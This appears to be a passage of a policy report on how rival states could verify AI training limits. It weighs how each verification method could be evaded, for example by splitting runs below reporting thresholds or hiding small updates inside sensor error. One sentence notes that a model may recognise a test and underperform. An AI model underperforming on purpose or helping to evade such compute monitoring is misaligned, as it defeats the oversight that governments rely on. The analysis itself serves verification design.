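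Large training runs are easier to observe because they need more chips or more time. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) judge that data centres with more than 100,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips are hard to hide because of their size and power use. Intelligence services could probably find sites with about 10,000 chips, but clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

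Updates are much harder to observe. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at half their top speed in 8-bit arithmetic would need about 58 days for a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but only 17 minutes for an update of 10²³ FLOP. The developer would also normally run the update in a data centre that other governments already know about and that serves customers day and night, so a satellite image would look the same before and after.

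### Six layers of verification

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, set out what a rival state would have to check:

- that the declared work on AI chips happened as described;
- that the declared models, data and code comply with the rules;
- that known data centres did no large undeclared work;
- that no large data centres are hidden.

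They propose six largely independent "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle cover the whole list. They designed these layers for work that occupies thousands of chips for several months. Detecting post-training presented as maintenance is outside that purpose, so the answers below are partly inferences from how each layer works.

**Security features in the chips.** The chips would run only approved system software and sign certificates recording which code, data and weights they had used. These certificates would extend attestation from the served model to its training history. They could expose even a small training run, because a job labelled as a parser repair should not need to produce new weights. But Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough. Fixing a design flaw could mean replacing millions of chips, and four million H100s at $30,000 each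 would cost $120 billion.

**Network taps** are separate devices that would log a random sample of the data passing between chips or servers. Trusted computers would then compare the sample with the declared work. Training produces different traffic from serving a model, so the comparison would probably reveal an undeclared update if the taps sampled often enough. Both governments would have to vet the devices, because someone could use a tap to spy on or sabotage the data centre.

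**Analog sensors** record power use, temperature and similar quantities. From these readings, the verifier estimates how much computation the chips did and checks whether the declared jobs account for it, while trusted chips rerun random segments of those jobs. In a month, 10,000 H100s could do about 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the speed assumed above. An update that took 10²³ FLOP would be 0.4% of that. If the estimate were accurate to within 5%, the margin of error would be about thirteen times the computation used for the update, so this layer would very probably fail to detect it.

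**Whistleblower programmes.** Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes simple and ready to use, but their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. If each person who knew had an independent 2% chance of reporting it, a project involving 500 people would almost certainly be reported, while an update involving 20 would have a 33% chance of being reported. The people who prepare an update would know what they had trained the model to do, which is information a sensor can't provide.

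**Interviews.** Inspectors could question the engineers separately about the update and look for inconsistencies in their answers. As in a company audit, this could expose a wrong label, but it fails if the engineers lie well or if the inspectors don't know which update to ask about.

National intelligence agencies could learn an update's purpose from a source inside the company or from intercepted messages. A government can do this without the other side's consent, but it may be unable to show its evidence to anyone else, as the United States found with the Soviet SS-25 missile.

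The three layers that rely on people could provide some assurance soon. Baker and colleagues expect the technical layers to remain open to circumvention until researchers make substantial progress, and call for pilot programmes and adversarial testing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years for developing chip features that could withstand secret cheating by a state. The Alignment Forum post *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* suggests that governments might need only around a year to implement simpler measures, such as frequently wiping the chips' memory and recomputing a sample of their outputs. None of these estimates is based on a working system at the scale of a commercial data centre.

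A developer may also declare the training accurately but misstate its purpose. The chips' certificates would then confirm, for example, that the chips ran reinforcement learning for three hours on a certain set of tasks. The verifier would still have to read the tasks or test the resulting model to decide whether the training was maintenance. Baker and colleagues suggest running such tests inside secure hardware to keep both the developer's weights and the verifier's questions secret. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried a version of this with Anthropic and OpenMined.

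### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence until it can be made safe. Their draft agreement would be led by the United States and China, and it sets three limits on training:

- Above 10²² FLOP, a country must report a training run before it starts and get approval for it.
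- Above 10²³ FLOP, post-training is banned.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, all training is banned.

A technical body could change these numbers or make exceptions for uses such as medical technology, subject to a veto by either government.

The draft defines a training run as any process that optimises a model's parameters, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer couldn't avoid the limits by calling the process maintenance. Any further training of a model that predates the agreement counts as post-training, regardless of the amount. Scher and colleagues counted 50 to 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP in mid-2025. Many have published weights, so governments can't realistically stop their use but could try to prevent large modifications.

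An update of 10²³ FLOP falls between the reporting threshold and the general ban, but it equals the limit for post-training. The draft prohibits only runs that exceed that limit, so this would be the largest post-training update it allows. The table shows how the draft would treat updates to the model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The times assume the same chip speed as before, and reinforcement learning would usually take longer because it uses chips less efficiently.

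| Size of update (FLOP) | Share of original training | Time on 16 H100s | Time on 100,000 H100s | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²¹ | 0.001% | 4 days | 51 seconds | No report |
| 5 × 10²² | 0.01% | 37 days | 8 minutes | Report, approval and monitoring |
| 10²³ | 0.02% | 73 days | 17 minutes | Report, approval and monitoring |
| 2 × 10²³ | 0.04% | 146 days | 34 minutes | Banned |

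These limits are far stricter than the EU's guideline for companies that modify someone else's model, which sets a threshold of one third of the original model's training compute. For this model, that would be about 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than a thousand times the draft's limit for post-training.

The column for 16 H100s matters because the draft requires countries to place any larger cluster in a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. The threshold leaves hobbyists unaffected, but outside the monitored facilities a banned training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take about two years, which is too slow to be practical.

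For an update in the reporting band, the country must give the technical body the training code, supervised access to the data and a FLOP estimate. American and Chinese inspectors must both be at the site and approve the run in writing. They check that it uses only techniques on an approved list, and they can't remove storage devices or data. During the run, the technical body can ask for checkpoints, including the final model, and can order a pause if it sees worrying capabilities. It can also approve small changes to the training procedure in advance, much as the FDA does for medical software.

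These powers would solve several problems that outside testers face. Inspectors could compare the model before and after training, using the developer's own checkpoints, and they would know what the training had rewarded. But a Chinese inspector could also block an American company's update, or the reverse. Urgent patches would mostly avoid this because they need little training. For example, fine-tuning the model on 100,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens would take about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP if it used 100 billion weights per token.

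Useful upgrades can also fall below the reporting threshold. Training the same model on a million worked mathematics solutions of 5,000 tokens each would take about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a third of the threshold. Whether this produced a material gain would depend on the quality of the solutions and what the model could already do.

The draft's limits apply to each training run separately. A developer could train a model twenty times with 5 × 10²¹ FLOP each, for a total of 10²³, without having to report any of the runs. Negotiators could fix this by applying the limits to all the compute used to train a model since the agreement took effect. California's law similarly adds up training compute to determine whether a model is large enough to be covered. A running total would account for training split into many small runs, just as comparing capability scores with a fixed baseline accounts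 for gains spread over many small updates.

The compute limits would weaken over time as training methods improve. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, and suggests that the recent trend is faster. At a factor of three, an improvement that needs 10²³ FLOP today would need less than 10²² in just over two years and would no longer require a report. The draft agreement would restrict research into more efficient training to prevent this. That restriction is one of its most controversial parts, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that limiting research is normally a bad idea.

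Scher and colleagues argue for such strict limits because they believe that superintelligence could cause human extinction and that nobody knows how much training would produce it. A government that gave this less weight would think it was giving up a great deal for the benefit, since the general ban is set below the compute used to train models such as DeepSeek-R1. They accept that the political will for the agreement doesn't exist, and propose building up to it in stages.

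### Reinforcement learning and ordinary serving

Much of the training behind recent updates is reinforcement learning, which is difficult to distinguish from serving customers because the chips usually spend most of the run on the same work, reading requests and generating text. Generating the answers to be scored tends to take longest because the model produces them one token at a time, whereas the step that adjusts the weights can process a finished answer all at once.

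One proposal is to cap the data traffic between groups of chips. Developers usually train a large model by running many copies of it on different examples. After each step, the copies have to combine their gradients, the calculated adjustments to the weights. Copies that serve customers don't need to exchange anything with one another. The cap should therefore make large-scale training impractically slow while still allowing developers to serve customers.

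Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate the difference in data traffic between training DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights, and serving it to customers. At two bytes per weight, the gradients come to 1.34 terabytes per training step. With a step about every ten seconds, each group of chips would have to send and receive more than 100 gigabytes per second. A group of 72 chips serving customers might produce 10,000 tokens per second on each chip, which at two bytes per token is only about 1.4 megabytes per second for the whole group.

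They also built a small prototype with four chips in two machines. Traffic between the machines averaged about 1 gigabyte per second during training and about 10 kilobytes per second, 100,000 times less, when serving text. Image generation reached 700 kilobytes per second, still below their proposed cap of 1 megabyte per second. At that cap, exchanging DeepSeek-R1's gradients once would take more than 15 days. The prototype used small models. Its software also ran on the operator's own machines, so a rival state would have no reason to trust the readings without more secure equipment.

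Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the cap against conventional training but left reinforcement learning, the kind of training that matters most here, to future work. They warn that the cap may not work against reinforcement learning, which combines a great deal of text generation with a small amount of weight adjustment. The cap also can't distinguish one served model from another, so it wouldn't by itself show that an update had replaced the old version.

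The cap could still help inspectors notice new weights arriving, because loading a model onto the machines exceeded it in the prototype. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest passing the weights through a server that the verifier trusts, which would check that they are allowed. They propose this to avoid false alarms, but it would also help detect updates. An inspector at that server could compare each set of weights with the public log of hashes, however the developer had trained it. This would work only for serving machines under the cap, and it could miss updates that change only the surrounding software.

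### Counting operations or testing the model

Counting FLOP has a clear advantage over testing because a model may recognise a test and underperform, but that doesn't change how much computation went into training it. MIRI would ideally limit capability directly, but it prefers compute limits because they apply before a dangerous model exists. Once somebody has trained such a model and copied its weights, a bad test result may come too late. Baker and colleagues add that checks on public products would miss models that a company or army uses only in private.

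These advantages are smaller for updates to models already in service, where the main question is what capabilities the model has gained. A FLOP count doesn't measure that, because the same 10²³ operations could train a model to refuse more requests or to write better exploits. MIRI concedes that the effect of post-training compute on performance is uncertain. A training log would have recorded no compute for GPT-6 Astra's 37-point gain, which came from a different harness.

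Direct testing is also available now, while the technical layers need years of development. The main difficulty with testing between rival states is getting access to the old and new versions, which secure hardware might eventually provide without revealing the weights. Testing is therefore the better investment for resolving disputes over a maintenance label. Compute records would help inspectors decide which updates to test first, and a large training run behind a supposed bug fix would justify a closer look even if test scores hadn't changed.

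### Talks between the United States and China

The two governments have so far agreed to much less than either kind of inspection. At a 2024 meeting in Switzerland, Chinese officials dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the discussion to US export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that the Chinese naturally saw American proposals to limit a capability as "a trap". The two sides did agree that November to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

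The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments in spring 2026. At a summit in late September, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for warning each other about dangerous AI incidents. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on which incidents to pass on. A mislabelled update would probably not qualify unless it had already caused harm.

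Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a Russian state media report, quotes the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" in the next stage. HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) adds that Trump and Xi were to advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, alongside a regional summit on 18 and 19 November. None of the steps announced before that meeting would require either country to declare training runs, hand over checkpoints or admit inspectors.

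VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most that relations would allow. IFP, an American think tank, recommends using the dialogue to develop joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and to prepare verification measures. An agreed method for comparing two versions of a model would be a modest start, because neither government would have to open its data centres. It could also prevent a repeat of the SS-25 dispute.
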